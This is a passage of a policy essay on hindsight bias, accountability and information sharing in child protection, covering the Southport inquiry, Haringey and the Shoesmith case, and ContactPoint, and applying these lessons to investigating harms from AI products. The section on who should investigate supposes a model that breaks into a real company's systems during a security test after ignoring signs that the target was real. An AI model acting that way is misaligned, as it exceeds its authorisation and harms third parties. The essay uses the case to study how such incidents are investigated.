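The war had only one real ending, so most of these students had been told a false one. They still thought the facts pointed towards the ending they had heard. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, but they could not ignore it.

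Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested whether hindsight affects legal blame in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). One group heard evidence as if at a hearing before a city decided whether to pay for a precaution against flooding. A second group heard parallel evidence as if at a trial, after the city had decided against the precaution and a flood had damaged someone's property. In the first group, 24% thought the city should take the precaution, while 57% of the second group thought the city had been negligent not to. A third group received instructions designed to counteract hindsight, but their answers did not differ significantly from the second group's.

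The experiment used an invented case, and a real court would have had more time and evidence. Even so, a city could make a choice that three-quarters of people thought reasonable and that most people later called negligent. But 43% of the second group still cleared the city, so hindsight did not determine everyone's answer.

Outcome bias makes a decision seem worse because it turned out badly, even if people agree about how predictable the harm was. It differs from hindsight bias, which makes the harm seem more predictable than it was. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey told students about a surgeon who had chosen to perform a heart operation with an 8% risk of death. Students rated the decision lower if the patient had died than if he had lived, although the stated risk was the same.

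A bad outcome can still be evidence about a decision that nobody saw. Suppose half of all toymakers test carefully and half are careless, and that 1% of the careful makers' toys injure a child, compared with 5% of the careless makers' toys. If a toy injures a child, the chance that its maker was careless is 83%. If only one toymaker in ten is careless, the chance falls to 36%. But a reviewer with the company's test records can judge its testing directly and has much less need to infer carelessness from the injury.

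Child protection reviewers are especially prone to hindsight bias because warning signs are so common. Munro's 1999 study cites an estimate that screening 10,000 children in the general population for known risk factors would correctly identify 33 high-risk cases, miss seven and wrongly flag 1,195 families. Only about one in 37 flagged families would be high-risk. After a death, reviewers read the file of one of the few families whose warning signs did indicate serious danger.

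### What the Southport records can support

Lopez, in *Victims at the heart of a damning inquiry*, quotes Fulford as "putting out of mind the so called benefits of hindsight" and still having no doubt that proper procedures and sensible steps would have prevented the Southport attack. There is no reason to doubt that he tried to set hindsight aside, but the people in Kamin and Rachlinski's third group also had instructions to help them do so, so a judge's assurance is not much protection against hindsight bias. A better test is whether records from before the attack support the finding on their own.

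On 17 October 2019, the deputy headteacher of The Acorns School asked AR why he had taken a knife to his previous school. According to the Southport Inquiry, he answered "to use it" and showed no remorse. On 4 December the school emailed a police officer, warning of "potential for a serious incident" if it could not get the right support for him. It was worried that services would overlook AR because he lived in Lancashire but had a doctor in neighbouring Sefton. Seven days later he attacked a pupil with a hockey stick. After his arrest he told a mental health worker that he had wanted to kill the boy he was looking for. He said he did not think he would have done it, and added, "Ideally, I wish I did it."

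Nobody who wrote these things down could have known about the 2024 murders. The school's email is particularly good evidence because it was a prediction that partly came true within a week.

The file also contains reassuring entries. In March 2020 police reported that they had found nothing significant on AR's electronic devices, and in January 2021 youth justice staff rated his risk as low. A reader who knows about the attack will give these entries less weight than the school's warnings. But even if AR had never hurt anyone again, the police would have been at fault for searching the devices with only very limited terms, and the forensic mental health team for closing the case without a structured assessment of the danger to others.

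Some of Fulford's conclusions are more vulnerable to hindsight than others. The records strongly support his view that AR was dangerous by December 2019. They also support the view that somebody should have assessed that danger properly. Officials did not need to predict an attack on a dance class, or even think a killing likely, for an assessment to be justified, because a precaution can be worth taking against an unlikely event.

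His conclusion that proper arrangements from December 2019 would very probably have prevented the attack is harder to support, because no earlier record can show what would have happened under them. The best evidence is what police would probably have found at AR's home if they had arrested him in March 2022. Predictions about the other four years are much less certain.

It would also help to know how many other 13-year-olds had said and done similar things in 2019 and then hurt nobody. Researchers could give experienced assessors AR's file from December 2019, disguised and mixed with the files of comparable boys, and ask them to rank the boys by how dangerous they seemed. If most assessors put AR near the top, hindsight would explain little of Fulford's finding. If they could not tell him apart from the others, agencies might still have needed to act, but they would have had to do the same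 for the other boys.

An earlier official review was less critical of how the three Prevent referrals were handled. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Southport attack Prevent Learning Review published* describes the decisions as in line with the policy of the time, in a system built for other kinds of risk. Fulford found that police should have sent all three referrals to a panel. The two accounts are closer than they seem if the policy itself was unsuitable. Munro's question about why the decision made sense would then apply to the people who wrote the policy as well as to the officers who followed it. Counter Terrorism Policing and the Home Office jointly commissioned the earlier review, which examined a programme they both helped to run.

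### Keeping a record of what a company knew

AI companies could make this kind of test much easier. Before each release, a company could write a dated assessment of what harm it expects, how likely it thinks the harm is, and what it has not tested. It could separately record who made the release decision and why, any objections from staff, and what results would have stopped the release. It could lodge copies of both documents with an outside body to prevent later editing. It would also need to keep the exact version of the model, its instructions and its filters, so that investigators could test the product a child had used.

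Putting a number on the risk lets other people check a company's judgement over time. If companies gave 200 products a 1% chance each of causing serious harm within a year, about two should cause it. If 20 do, the companies are badly underestimating the risk. One injury from one product is very weak evidence about whether its forecast was good. Few companies release 200 products, so a regulator would probably have to combine forecasts from several companies.

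Reviewers could also judge a decision before learning how it turned out. Suppose a child comes to serious harm after using the homework app described at the start. Someone who won't judge the apps assembles its file as it stood on launch day and mixes it with the files of nine similar apps that have no known victims. For each app, the reviewers write down whether they would have released it and what else they would have tested. They learn which app led to harm only after recording their answers.

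If the reviewers reject only the homework app, its maker should have to explain why it did worse than the other nine. If they approve all ten, the harm may have come from a danger that nobody in the industry tests for, and punishing one company would not reveal it. If they reject eight of the ten, including the homework app, ordinary practice is poor and the other seven companies have been lucky to avoid similar harm. A conventional investigation would look only at the company whose product harmed someone, so it could fail to tell these cases apart.

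The method works less well for famous cases, because almost all reviewers in the field would recognise a file about a talking bear and a box of matches. The file also contains only what the company wrote, and a careless company may have written very little. Reviewers should therefore treat a missing test as a finding, so that a company gains nothing by not testing.

Organisations can also use paperwork to avoid blame. Munro's article in German describes organisations that lay down a correct procedure for every case, partly so they can show after a tragedy that their staff followed it. A company could similarly produce a polished risk assessment that had no effect on its product. Reviewers should look for cases where an assessment delayed a release or changed the design.

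### Who should investigate

An AI system's developer usually understands it best and can start investigating soonest. Suppose a developer's model breaks into a real company's computers during a security test. Its instructions described the test as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. The developer investigates and concludes that the model ignored signs that its target was real.

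Publishing a conclusion so critical of its own model would count in the developer's favour, but the developer would still be judging its own product and choosing what to examine and publish. An outside investigator could scrutinise the people involved as closely as the model. Somebody misconfigured the test, and perhaps somebody else should have checked the connection before it began. Munro would also want to know why the mistake had seemed unimportant or gone unnoticed.

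Hindsight can also affect judgements about a model's behaviour. Once people know that a system was real, they can more easily see the signs of this in the transcript. Investigators could check for this effect by mixing the transcript with others from genuine simulations and asking reviewers who do not know which is which how clear the evidence was. They could also rerun the same situation with one detail changed, if the company has kept that version of the model.

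A regulator would be more independent than the company, but it might have approved the product or ignored earlier complaints about it. Counter Terrorism Policing was in a similar position when it helped commission a review of Prevent. Aviation deals with this by having a separate body investigate accidents. An equivalent body for AI could trace a harm through the whole supply chain and demand records from the developer, the toymaker and the shop at the same time. It would be slower than an internal team and would need expensive technical staff, so it could take only the most serious cases. Companies would review the rest themselves, perhaps with outsiders checking a random sample.

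An investigator also needs legal powers to obtain evidence, because without them they would have to rely on whatever the company chose to provide. Even a state government can end up in court over access to a company's information. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, accusing it of obstructing state inquiries, though the accusation may turn out to be wrong. The law could require companies to preserve the relevant records from the moment they learn of a serious harm, so that evidence is not lost during a long dispute over access.

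### Letting powerful companies off

The strongest objection to learning before blame is that it was designed to protect people with little power but might end up protecting powerful companies. A tired social worker responsible for 19 families deserves some understanding. A company that launches a children's product without enough testing, then explains how its internal processes made this seem reasonable, may have much less reason to ask for the same understanding.

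Bereaved families may object for similar reasons. Chris Walker, the lawyer for the families of the three girls killed in Southport, said their priority was to prevent another attack but that they also wanted individuals and systems held accountable. Lopez reports that Walker threatened to name officials publicly unless there was disciplinary action, reform and job losses. Vera Baird, a former victims' commissioner, called such inquiries "pointless" unless people are held to account. She pointed out that the officials who made the mistakes might still be making them.

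Supporters of the systems approach reply that they never meant to abolish accountability. *At a glance*, a short guide to the approach, describes moving beyond blame as "not a tolerance for an absence of accountability". Munro concedes that a systems investigation is poorly suited to identifying who is responsible, and that its findings might look like excuses. She suggests dealing with blame in separate disciplinary proceedings, so that investigators can concentrate on causes. Those proceedings should still distinguish a bad decision from a bad result. *Avoidable and unavoidable mistakes in child protection work* points out that a child's death does not prove that any professional was incompetent.

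Separate proceedings for learning and for blame work only if people believe that what they say in the first will not reach the second. In England, the law generally prevents the body that investigates safety in the health service from disclosing what staff tell it, although the High Court can order disclosure. In the United States, families suing over a plane crash cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's official report as evidence, but they can use the facts its investigators collected.

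A similar rule for AI could protect an engineer's candid interview while leaving the company's logs, test results and release decisions available to the courts. A company could not make an embarrassing document secret by giving it to the safety investigator. The protection would belong to the employee, and it would not cover someone who had destroyed evidence or knowingly released a dangerous product.

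This would not entirely remove the tension between learning and liability. Lawyers might advise staff to say as little as possible to anyone, and families could learn from an investigator's published findings where to look for evidence, even if a court could not read them. Families would also lose evidence that might be the most persuasive in the case, such as an engineer's own account of why the company skipped a test. They could still call the engineer as a witness in their lawsuit, where the engineer would have to answer under oath.

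## What happened when child protection put someone in charge

After Victoria Climbié's death, Parliament put a named official in charge of each English council's children's services. In 2008, after another child died, a minister removed one of these officials, who learned of it from the television news. England therefore has some experience of what an accountable owner can do and what can happen to one, although the job was much narrower than the Climbié inquiry had recommended.

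### What Lord Laming wanted

*The Victoria Climbié Inquiry* (Laming, 2003) was harder on senior managers than on the staff who had met Victoria. Laming noted that several junior staff in Haringey faced disciplinary action while some of their most senior officers moved to other, presumably better paid, jobs. The chief executive of Brent council described his own role as "strategic". A Haringey councillor said that when she asked questions, the director of social services told her everything was okay. Laming concluded that the "single most important change" must be a clear line of accountability from top to bottom, so that nobody in charge could again claim not to have known.

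He considered and rejected a national agency to take over child protection. He thought that protecting children was inseparable from helping their families, and that the new agency would mostly employ the same people. He warned that putting staff from several agencies into one dedicated team might blur their separate duties. He also had little faith in reorganisation. Haringey had recently split its housing and social services departments, just as Ealing was merging its own.

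He proposed a chain of command. In each area, the council's chief executive would chair a board of senior officers from the police, health, education, housing, probation and social services. The board would identify what each agency spent on vulnerable children so that it could use the money flexibly. It would also appoint a director responsible for services and for how well the agencies worked together. The board would answer to a local committee, the committee to a new National Agency for Children and Families, and the agency to a board of ministers.

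### The job Parliament created

The *Children Act 2004* kept the director but changed the job. Under section 18, each council appoints its own director of children's services, who is responsible for the council's education and children's social care work. Councils could appoint one from April 2005 and had to have one from January 2008. The director has no authority over the police, and is responsible for health only where the council carries out NHS functions by agreement.

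The government also decided against the National Agency, which disappointed Victoria's parents (Salari 2003, *Climbie's parents disappointed with green paper*). Even so, the statutory guidance on the director's job, *Roles and Responsibilities*, quotes Laming's words about a clear line of accountability and presents the director and the lead councillor as the top of it. The directors' own association, ADCS, describes a more modest role in *What is a director of children's services?*, in which directors influence police, health services and schools that the council doesn't control.

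Laming proposed a director who would work for all the agencies, but the director Parliament created works only for the council. England's record therefore tests putting one person in charge of the council's share of the work, and is a much weaker guide to the Southport Inquiry's proposal, which covers every agency.

### Peter Connelly and Sharon Shoesmith

Peter Connelly was 17 months old and on a child protection plan when he died in Haringey in August 2007. Haringey's first director of children's services, Sharon Shoesmith, had been a teacher, a schools inspector and the borough's director of education, but had never worked in social care. Her deputy, Cecilia Hitchen, had worked in social care and ran child protection from day to day. This gap in the director's experience was a foreseeable result of putting two large services, education and social care, under one person, who would probably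 know only one of them well.

The fullest account of what followed is the Court of Appeal's judgment, reproduced in Employment Cases Update's *Shoesmith v Ofsted & Others* (2011). The trial of Peter's mother, her boyfriend and the boyfriend's brother ended on 11 November 2008, and newspapers began attacking Haringey. The next day Ed Balls, the minister responsible for children, asked Ofsted and two other inspectorates for an urgent report on the borough. Such an inspection normally took five months, but Balls wanted the report by 1 December.

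The report was severe. It found that social care, health and the police did not communicate consistently. Managers had not made sure that people who reported concerns got written feedback, although the Climbié inquiry had called for it. (Lancashire police still had the same problem with their referrals about AR more than a decade later.) The inspectors also criticised the local safeguarding board for not having an independent chair, although Shoesmith chaired it as director, which the government's own guidance recommended.

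As was usual for Ofsted, the report named nobody. But on the morning of 1 December, inspectors told Balls in person that Shoesmith had "got no grip" and had relied on a deputy who was not up to the job. Within hours he ordered Haringey to replace her and told a press conference that she was not fit for office. *The Sun* had organised a petition for her sacking, and he said he recognised its force. A week later a council panel dismissed her without notice or compensation.

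### What the judges said about accountability

Shoesmith lost in the High Court, but in May 2011 the Court of Appeal ruled that Balls and Haringey had both acted unlawfully. It rejected her claim against Ofsted because the inspectors had examined a system rather than her personal conduct, and had raised the gist of their main concerns with her or her staff.

The government's lawyers had argued for an extreme version of the single-owner idea. They said the purpose of the 2004 reform was to create one point of responsibility, so a director could not defend herself by saying that she had delegated the work. In their view, she was accountable for her department's failure whether or not she was personally to blame, so Balls did not need to hear her side.

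Lord Justice Maurice Kay disagreed. In his view, accountability means that a person has to explain what went wrong, and they need a proper chance to do so. If the explanation is not good enough, "then consequences will follow". ObiterJ (2011) used his best-known line as the title of a blog post, *"Accountability" is not synonymous with "Heads must roll"*, which also quotes the government's insistence that removing her had been right in principle.

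The court also rejected the argument from Balls's lawyers that there had been no time for a hearing. Peter had been dead for more than a year, and Shoesmith was not a front-line social worker who might endanger a particular child. Somebody else could have run the service for a few weeks while she answered the criticisms. The court would not assume that a hearing would have been pointless either, because Shoesmith might have talked about the division of work with her deputy, the budget, or the difficulty of running services in a deprived part of London.

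Haringey argued that the minister's order had left it with little choice. All three judges found the council's own procedure unfair, partly because its chief executive had publicly ruled out a pay-off before the hearing. Two also held that the dismissal was invalid because it rested on an unlawful order. An AI company that sacked a manager because a regulator or a large customer demanded it might similarly have to justify the decision as its own.

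The court said repeatedly that it had no view on whether Shoesmith was to blame or should have kept her job, so the judgment did not clear her. *In Shoesmith's shadow* (Thomas, 2011) reports that Balls's department and Haringey both sought permission to appeal. The Supreme Court refused permission, and Haringey later settled with her for a reported £680,000.

### The rise in care applications

Critics of blame predict that punishing people at the top will make everyone below them more cautious. In child protection, caution can mean asking a family court to place a child in the council's care. *Three weeks in November... three years on* (Guy, Blessington and Green, 2012) gives figures for these applications in England from Cafcass, the public body that represents children in these cases.

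| Year (April to March) | Care applications | Applications per 10,000 children |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–08 | 6,323 | 5.8 |
| 2008–09 | 6,488 | 5.9 |
| 2009–10 | 8,832 | 8.0 |
| 2010–11 | 9,204 | 8.3 |
| 2011–12 | 10,218 | 9.2 |

The rise in care applications seems to have started in late 2008. CYP Now's *Care proceeding applications soar after Baby P case* (2009) reports 592 applications in November 2008, when the story broke, and 716 in December, as criticism of Haringey grew. The Independent's *Children in care numbers soar* (2009) adds that the June 2009 total was more than double that of June 2008.

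June 2008 is a poor starting point, though. Macleod, Hart and colleagues (2010) found in *The impact of the Baby Peter case on applications for care orders* that applications had dipped earlier in 2008 and were already rising again between July and September, before the publicity. New court procedures had created extra paperwork for councils from that April, and councils had also started paying the costs of these cases. Some of the later rise was therefore a recovery, but the total for 2011–12 was still 62% higher than in 2007–08, the last year before those changes.

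There is some evidence of defensive practice, meaning decisions people make mainly to protect themselves from blame. Cafcass said in 2009 that some social workers were referring less serious concerns for fear of "under-reacting". Macleod and colleagues, who surveyed directors and studied six councils closely, found that in some areas other agencies had become keener to pass responsibility for children to the council. Several people in the study mentioned defensive practice, but always attributed it to another team, council or agency.

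The other explanation is that councils had been leaving children in danger for too long and were now correcting this. To test it, Guy and colleagues asked children's guardians, the social workers Cafcass appoints to represent children in court, to judge 247 cases from three weeks in November 2011. They then compared the answers with a survey about the same weeks in 2008.

| Guardians' view of the application | November 2008 | November 2011 |
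|---|---|---|
| Came at the right time | 53.7% | 67.1% |
| Came too late | 43.9% | 28.8% |
| Came too early | 2.4% | 4.1% |

If those percentages held for the whole year, premature applications rose from about 156 in 2008–09 to about 419 in 2011–12. That increase of 263 is only 7% of the total increase of 3,730. The guardians saw a possible alternative to court in 14.6% of the 2011 cases, a broader measure of unnecessary applications that comes to about 1,490 over a full year. Even if all of those cases would have stayed out of court three years earlier, they would explain only 40% of the rise.

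These numbers are rough. Only a fifth of the guardians approached for the earlier survey replied, and its figure for premature applications rests on two answers. Guardians also see only the cases that reach court. They had lived through the same scandal as everyone else, and nearly half of the written answers about the cause of the rise mentioned Peter. If the whole profession had become less willing to tolerate risk, guardians would have approved of more applications even if councils were becoming too cautious.

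Still, earlier under-reaction probably explains more of the rise than defensive practice does. Both can be present in the same case, because a frightened social worker may finally take a case to court that should have gone there a year before. The fear also harmed the workforce. Macleod and colleagues describe falling morale, long absences through stress and the loss of experienced staff. Nobody can say how much of this came from Shoesmith's removal and how much from Peter's death and the newspaper coverage.

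Amazon's sudden removal of AI toys in 2026 may likewise have been overdue, overcautious, or overdue for some toys and overcautious for others. Independent testers could check this as the guardians did, by examining a sample of the removed toys and judging how many should have been removed.

### Three equal partners and a new team

Parliament's next reform spread responsibility more widely. A 2017 Act replaced local safeguarding boards with three safeguarding partners, the council, the police and the NHS. The partners had a joint and equal duty to organise child protection in their area, though councils kept their directors. Every area had to have the new arrangements running by the end of September 2019.

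Lancashire therefore had both a director and three equal partners that winter, yet nobody at the meetings about AR took charge of the risk. Although this was only one case, and an unusual one, the partners' equal duty to make arrangements had not settled whose job it was to act.

The *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* partly returns to a single owner. Section 3 requires the partners in each area to set up at least one multi-agency child protection team. Each team must include a social worker, someone with experience in education, a health professional, and a police officer or police employee with experience of child protection. The team supports the council in its section 47 duty to investigate, which stays with the council.

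This partly answers Laming's worry about blurred duties, because a team member who is unsure who must investigate can look it up. The partners can also require certain other agencies to agree a written memorandum on how they will help the team, which those agencies must then follow. But the council will have more help than before with about the same authority, because section 3 doesn't let it give orders to the team's nurse or police officer, who come from organisations with their own priorities.

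### The Child Protection Authority

The government is also planning a national body. An inquiry into child sexual abuse recommended one in 2022, and the UK Government's *Establishing a Child Protection Authority in England* (2026) set out the plan in July. The Authority would replace the Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel. It could require agencies to hand over data and evidence, and their leaders to attend its meetings. Where failings persisted, it could direct agencies to carry out learning or improvement work. It could also challenge services that councils and others pay outside organisations to run, and advise ministers and inspectorates on what to inspect.

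The Authority would not be a regulator or a training provider, and it would not take over the inspectorates' work. The government accepts that shortages of staff and money often prevent improvement, but the Authority could only report these shortages, not fix them. Its proposed powers don't include running a council's services, removing a director or managing an individual child's case. If the Authority had existed in 2019, it might later have made Lancashire's agencies change how they worked, but it would not have been responsible for AR.

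All this depends on a new law, which the government promises "when parliamentary time allows". It is still considering further powers and expects to spend 2027 preparing. Family Law's *Lord Laming's report on child protection* describes how Laming called for an earlier national body, the National Safeguarding Delivery Unit, in 2009 after Peter's death. The unit opened that July, and the next government closed it in 2010.

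### Did any of it save lives?

None of this research shows whether putting a director in charge reduced deaths or serious harm. Guy and colleagues counted court applications and asked guardians about them, and Macleod and colleagues mostly asked council staff what had changed. The government's plan for the Authority contains no estimate of how many children it would protect. Sinclair and Corden (2005) examined Laming's proposals early on in *A Management Solution to Keeping Children Safe*. According to the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's summary of the same name, they predicted that the reforms would probably be ineffective or harmful.

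Some councils might have had a director between April 2005 and January 2008 while others did not, but deaths and serious injuries are rare enough that it would have been difficult to learn much by comparing the two groups. Laming cites an estimate of 90 serious case reviews a year. Suppose that half of England's children lived in areas with a director and half in areas without one. If directors made no difference, each half would have about 45 cases a year. Chance alone would typically make the two counts differ by about the square root of their total, here √90 or 9.5, and a difference of twice that would not be surprising. Directors would therefore have had to prevent about 40% of cases for the effect to show in one year's figures, and nearly 20% for it to show in five years' figures.

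### What an AI owner would need

The Haringey case suggests what to avoid when giving someone this job, including at an AI company. If the law made one manager at a toymaker accountable for a talking bear, that manager, like a director of children's services, would have authority over only part of the work. The manager would have no authority over the company that supplied the model. The manager would therefore need the power to stop a sale and a written statement of what the job covers, like the one a senior manager at a bank has.

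The manager would also need to see problems directly. The Haringey councillor had only the director's word that everything was okay, and the inspectors in 2008 thought the borough's agencies relied too much on performance figures without looking closely at the quality of the work. A toy company's figures might show that its filters block 99% of bad requests but not that they weaken after an hour. An owner who regularly read complaints and whole conversations would have a better chance of noticing this.

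In 1998–99 the government's funding formula allowed Brent council £28 million for children's and families' services, but the council spent only £14.5 million. Laming held councillors and senior managers responsible for underfunding of this kind. An AI owner who can't pay for testing is held responsible for someone else's decision. If the company won't give the owner a protected budget, it should at least have to record who refused the money and why.

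Protecting a manager from arbitrary dismissal would probably require a new law. Shoesmith could ask the courts to review her dismissal because an Act of Parliament required her post to exist. A manager at a private company would normally have only an ordinary employment claim, and in 2011 compensation for unfair dismissal was capped at just over £60,000. A law creating the role could require the company to put its criticisms in writing, give the manager time to reply, and leave the decision to someone who had not already announced the result.

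A toymaker can withdraw a dangerous bear the same afternoon it learns of the danger, and still take a month to decide whether the person responsible should keep their job. Balls treated the two as equally urgent, and this was much of what went wrong. Unlike Shoesmith, an AI owner may also risk losing their job for delaying a profitable product that has not hurt anyone yet.

These protections shouldn't make the owner impossible to remove. Laming's original complaint was that senior people had escaped the consequences of Victoria's death, and the Court of Appeal left ministers and councils free to dismiss a director whose explanation was not good enough.

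### A comparison that could settle it

To find out whether putting one person in charge works better than sharing responsibility, the government would have to try both at the same time. It could give randomly chosen areas the director Laming originally proposed, with a budget and responsibilities covering every agency, while the other areas kept three equal partners. Since deaths are rare, researchers would also need to count more common events, such as warnings that nobody followed up or children seriously injured again after a referral. People who did not know which system an area used should judge the case files.

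An experiment with AI products would be quicker. Suppose a regulator chose 200 AI products for children and required 100 of them, picked at random, to have an accountable owner. The companies behind the other 100 would have duties divided by role, with no single owner. Testers would find a fault in each product, report it to any company in the chain, and check a month later whether anyone had fixed it. If companies fixed about half the faults overall, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than 14 percentage points between the groups, so a result of 60% against 40% would be fairly convincing.

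The experiment would show which system gets faults fixed, which is not quite the same as preventing injuries. Companies might also behave better because they knew about the experiment. 200 products may be hard to find, so the regulator would probably have to include children's apps as well as toys.

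## Whether sharing more information prevents harm

All four proposals depend on warnings reaching people who can act on them. An accountable owner needs to hear what suppliers know. Companies with separate duties need to hear about faults that begin in another company's work, and companies that share liability need to see enough of one another's work to check it. Reviewers can learn only from records that somebody keeps and hands over. Inquiries into children's deaths have called for better information sharing for fifty years, but researchers have hardly tested whether it prevents harm.

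### What the Rees Centre looked for

In December 2022 the Department for Education commissioned the Rees Centre, a research group at the University of Oxford, to review the evidence. Feinstein, Hyde-Dryden and colleagues reported in *Overcoming Behavioural & Cultural Barriers to Multi-agency Information Sharing* that they had found "no evidence" of how improvements in information sharing affect child deaths. They also found no evidence on which of the many ways to improve information sharing work best.

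The researchers began with existing reviews from any year that included at least one British study. They then searched Oxford's library catalogue and five academic databases for work published in English between 2013 and 2023, followed up references, and checked the websites of government bodies and charities. They also held two expert roundtables and questioned contacts abroad. They did not have time for a full systematic review and accept that they may have missed older studies. Most of what they found came from small studies, each covering one council area, or from reviews of deaths and serious injuries.

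The search was wide enough to suggest that good studies are scarce, but a lack of studies doesn't show that sharing information is useless. Feinstein and colleagues think the logic behind sharing is clear, but they also give reasons why it might not help much. Staff in children's services already ration their time, knowing they will leave many needs unmet, so a fuller picture of a family may not lead to more help. The Department for Education's *Improving multi-agency information sharing* (2023) adds that rising referrals and staff shortages can together cause "information overload".

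In a hypothetical group of 100 children in danger, warnings about 60 reach the right agency, staff act on a third of those warnings, and their action prevents harm half the time, so the agency protects 10 children. If a new computer system delivered warnings about 90 of the children, the agency would protect 15. But if the system also carried so many trivial messages that staff acted on only a fifth of the warnings, the agency would protect only nine.

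The evidence is better for a different kind of sharing. In Cardiff, hospital staff asked people injured in assaults where they were attacked and with what weapon. The hospital removed the patients' names and passed the details to the police and the council, which used them to change patrols and target particular bars and streets. Curtis Florence and colleagues compared Cardiff with 14 similar cities in the *BMJ* in 2011. Monthly hospital admissions for violence fell from seven to five per 100,000 people in Cardiff and rose from five to eight elsewhere. Cardiff was not chosen at random, and its partnership may have been unusually energetic, but the difference is large.

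The Cardiff data listed violent streets, so the police could easily see what to do with it, and nobody had to decide whether a particular resident was dangerous. Most information sharing in child protection requires someone to judge whether a particular person is dangerous, and it is harder to see what to do with the information.

### ContactPoint

England's most ambitious attempt at sharing information was ContactPoint, a national children's database that grew out of Laming's report on Victoria Climbié. It was meant to cover every child in England up to 18, about 11 million in all, and some young people up to 25. Each entry gave the child's name, address and date of birth, with contact details for parents, school, GP and any other service involved. It contained no case notes, so a doctor worried about a bruise could find out that the child had a social worker and telephone them, but could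 not read the social worker's notes.

Setting up the ContactPoint database cost about £224 million, or roughly £20 per child, and the government expected to spend another £41 million a year running it. More than 300,000 people were to have access. In 2007 the tax authority lost two discs containing the child benefit records of 25 million people, which made promises about the security of another large database harder to believe. The government delayed the launch while it reviewed ContactPoint's security. Feinstein and colleagues describe further disputes over the database's accuracy, its cost and the surveillance of families.

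Staff in the first areas began using ContactPoint in 2009. The coalition government that took office in May 2010 had already decided to scrap it, and switched it off that August. Ministers thought it disproportionate to keep a record of every child that so many staff could see, when only a minority needed protection. ContactPoint ran too briefly for anyone to learn whether it kept children safer.

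It might not have helped much in AR's case, where agencies usually knew which other services were involved.

### The duty to share and the single identifier

The *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* uses a legal duty instead of a national database. The duty covers councils, the police, NHS bodies, schools, nurseries, prisons and probation, along with those who provide services for them, such as GPs.

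If one of these bodies has information that it considers relevant to a child's safety or welfare, it must share that information with another body whenever it thinks doing so may help the other's safeguarding work. The information can be about someone other than the child, such as a parent's new partner. The only general exception is where the body thinks that sharing the information would harm the child more than withholding it. The same test applies when another body asks for information, and sharing under the duty does not breach confidentiality.

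The duty has begun. The Department for Education's *Information sharing duty statutory guidance* (2026) gave September 2026 as the start, and the guidance came into force on 30 September (Powell, 2026, *From today 30 September new Information Duty Statutory Guidance comes into force*). It is far too early for results.

Safeguarding Network's *New Information Sharing Duty*, written for schools, explains that the guidance calls asking for consent a "false choice" because organisations will ordinarily have another legal basis for sharing. They should still be open with families about sharing information. The council that refused to give Presfield High AR's history without a parent's consent would now find that refusal much harder to defend.

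The duty is weaker for recipients. A school that emails a file to a colleague who is off sick has shared it, and section 4 of the Act doesn't require anyone to read it, understand it or take responsibility for the danger. The sender decides what is relevant, and the section sets no penalty for a wrong decision. Its wording also centres on the welfare of the child the information is about. A record of AR's violence would probably qualify, because the violence also harmed his own welfare, but Parliament didn't mainly have in mind children who endanger others.

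Council directors found the draft guidance's treatment of confidentiality "broadly helpful" but wanted other points made clearer, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Directors of Children's Services urge greater clarity in information sharing duty* (2026).

The Act also allows for a single identifier, a number that agencies would put on a child's records so that different computer systems could match them. This would have helped match AR's misspelt Prevent records. The identifier is not yet in use nationally, but Lucas (2026), in *DfE to test integrating NHS numbers into school systems*, reports that ministers plan to introduce it through regulations by 2029. They have tested the NHS number as the identifier in Wigan and other areas and are preparing to test it in schools' software. Privacy experts worry about what could happen if the numbers leaked.

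Using the same number to identify a child does not give agencies access to each other's records. In its 2023 report, the Department for Education called the NHS number a "small but significant part of the jigsaw" and put more emphasis on connecting agencies' computer systems. A study it had commissioned in 2016 found only limited evidence that an identifier would bring benefits.

### A million users and a hundred at risk

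Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and 100 of them are at serious risk of harming someone or being harmed. An automated check flags 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It finds 90 people at risk and raises 9,999 false alarms, so only about one flag in 112 is right.

Suppose a second company, perhaps a games platform, runs an equally good check on the same people. If the two checks make their errors independently, both will flag 81% of the people at risk (0.9 × 0.9) and 0.01% of the rest (0.01 × 0.01).

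| Who gets a visit | At risk and found | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone the first company flags | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Anyone both companies flag | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Anyone either company flags | 99 | 19,898 | 0.5% |

Requiring both flags misses nine more people at risk but spares about 9,900 others a visit. This is the best argument for letting organisations combine what they know. The last row shows the danger of passing on every worry. England has now made reporting child sexual abuse mandatory, and Feinstein and colleagues note that council directors had feared a significant increase in unsubstantiated referrals.

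This calculation depends heavily on the two companies' checks being independent, and often they aren't. A teenager who writes horror stories may alarm both companies because of the stories. The companies may also use the same AI model to read messages, in which case it will make the same mistakes for both. Or the second company may flag someone because it has heard about the first company's flag, so that one suspicion looks like two. If the second check wrongly flags 20% of the people whom the first has wrongly flagged, instead of 1%, there will be about 2,000 false alarms instead of 100. Even if the checks still find 81 people at risk, only about 4% of the people flagged by both companies will actually be at risk.

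A rule that requires two flags finds nobody if one company never shares its flags, and about 40 people if that company shares half of them. The other company could act on its own flags alone, but it would then have nearly 10,000 false alarms again.

People can also mistake a missing reply for a clean result. After one company flags a user, the chance that the user is at risk is about one in 112. If the second company checks and finds nothing, the chance falls to about one in 1,100. If it hasn't replied, the chance is still about one in 112, so this mistake makes the risk look about ten times smaller than it is. Agencies that stepped back from AR because others were involved made a similar mistake. A useful sharing system would therefore record whether each organisation had checked, as well as what it had found.

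### What AI companies hold and what they must report

AI companies hold information about faulty products and about users whose behaviour is worrying, and the two need different treatment. A developer has its test results, the flags from its automated checks and a list of the customers it has cut off. A deployer often has the whole conversation and the user's stated age. A shop has a list of buyers, so it is the best placed of the three to warn families about a toy already in their homes.

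Reports about faulty products, like the Cardiff data, needn't name anyone, and the recipient can check them by testing the product. Reports about users involve the false alarms described in the example, and a mistake can send the police to an innocent person's home.

The main AI laws in the EU, California and New York deal mostly with products and models.

| | Incident reports | Conversation logs | Telling police about a user |
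|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents. Providers of high-risk systems will normally have 15 days, or 10 after a death | High-risk systems: at least six months, once those rules apply | Nothing in the AI Act, but another law covers hosting services |
| California | Developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No general duty to keep them | No general duty |
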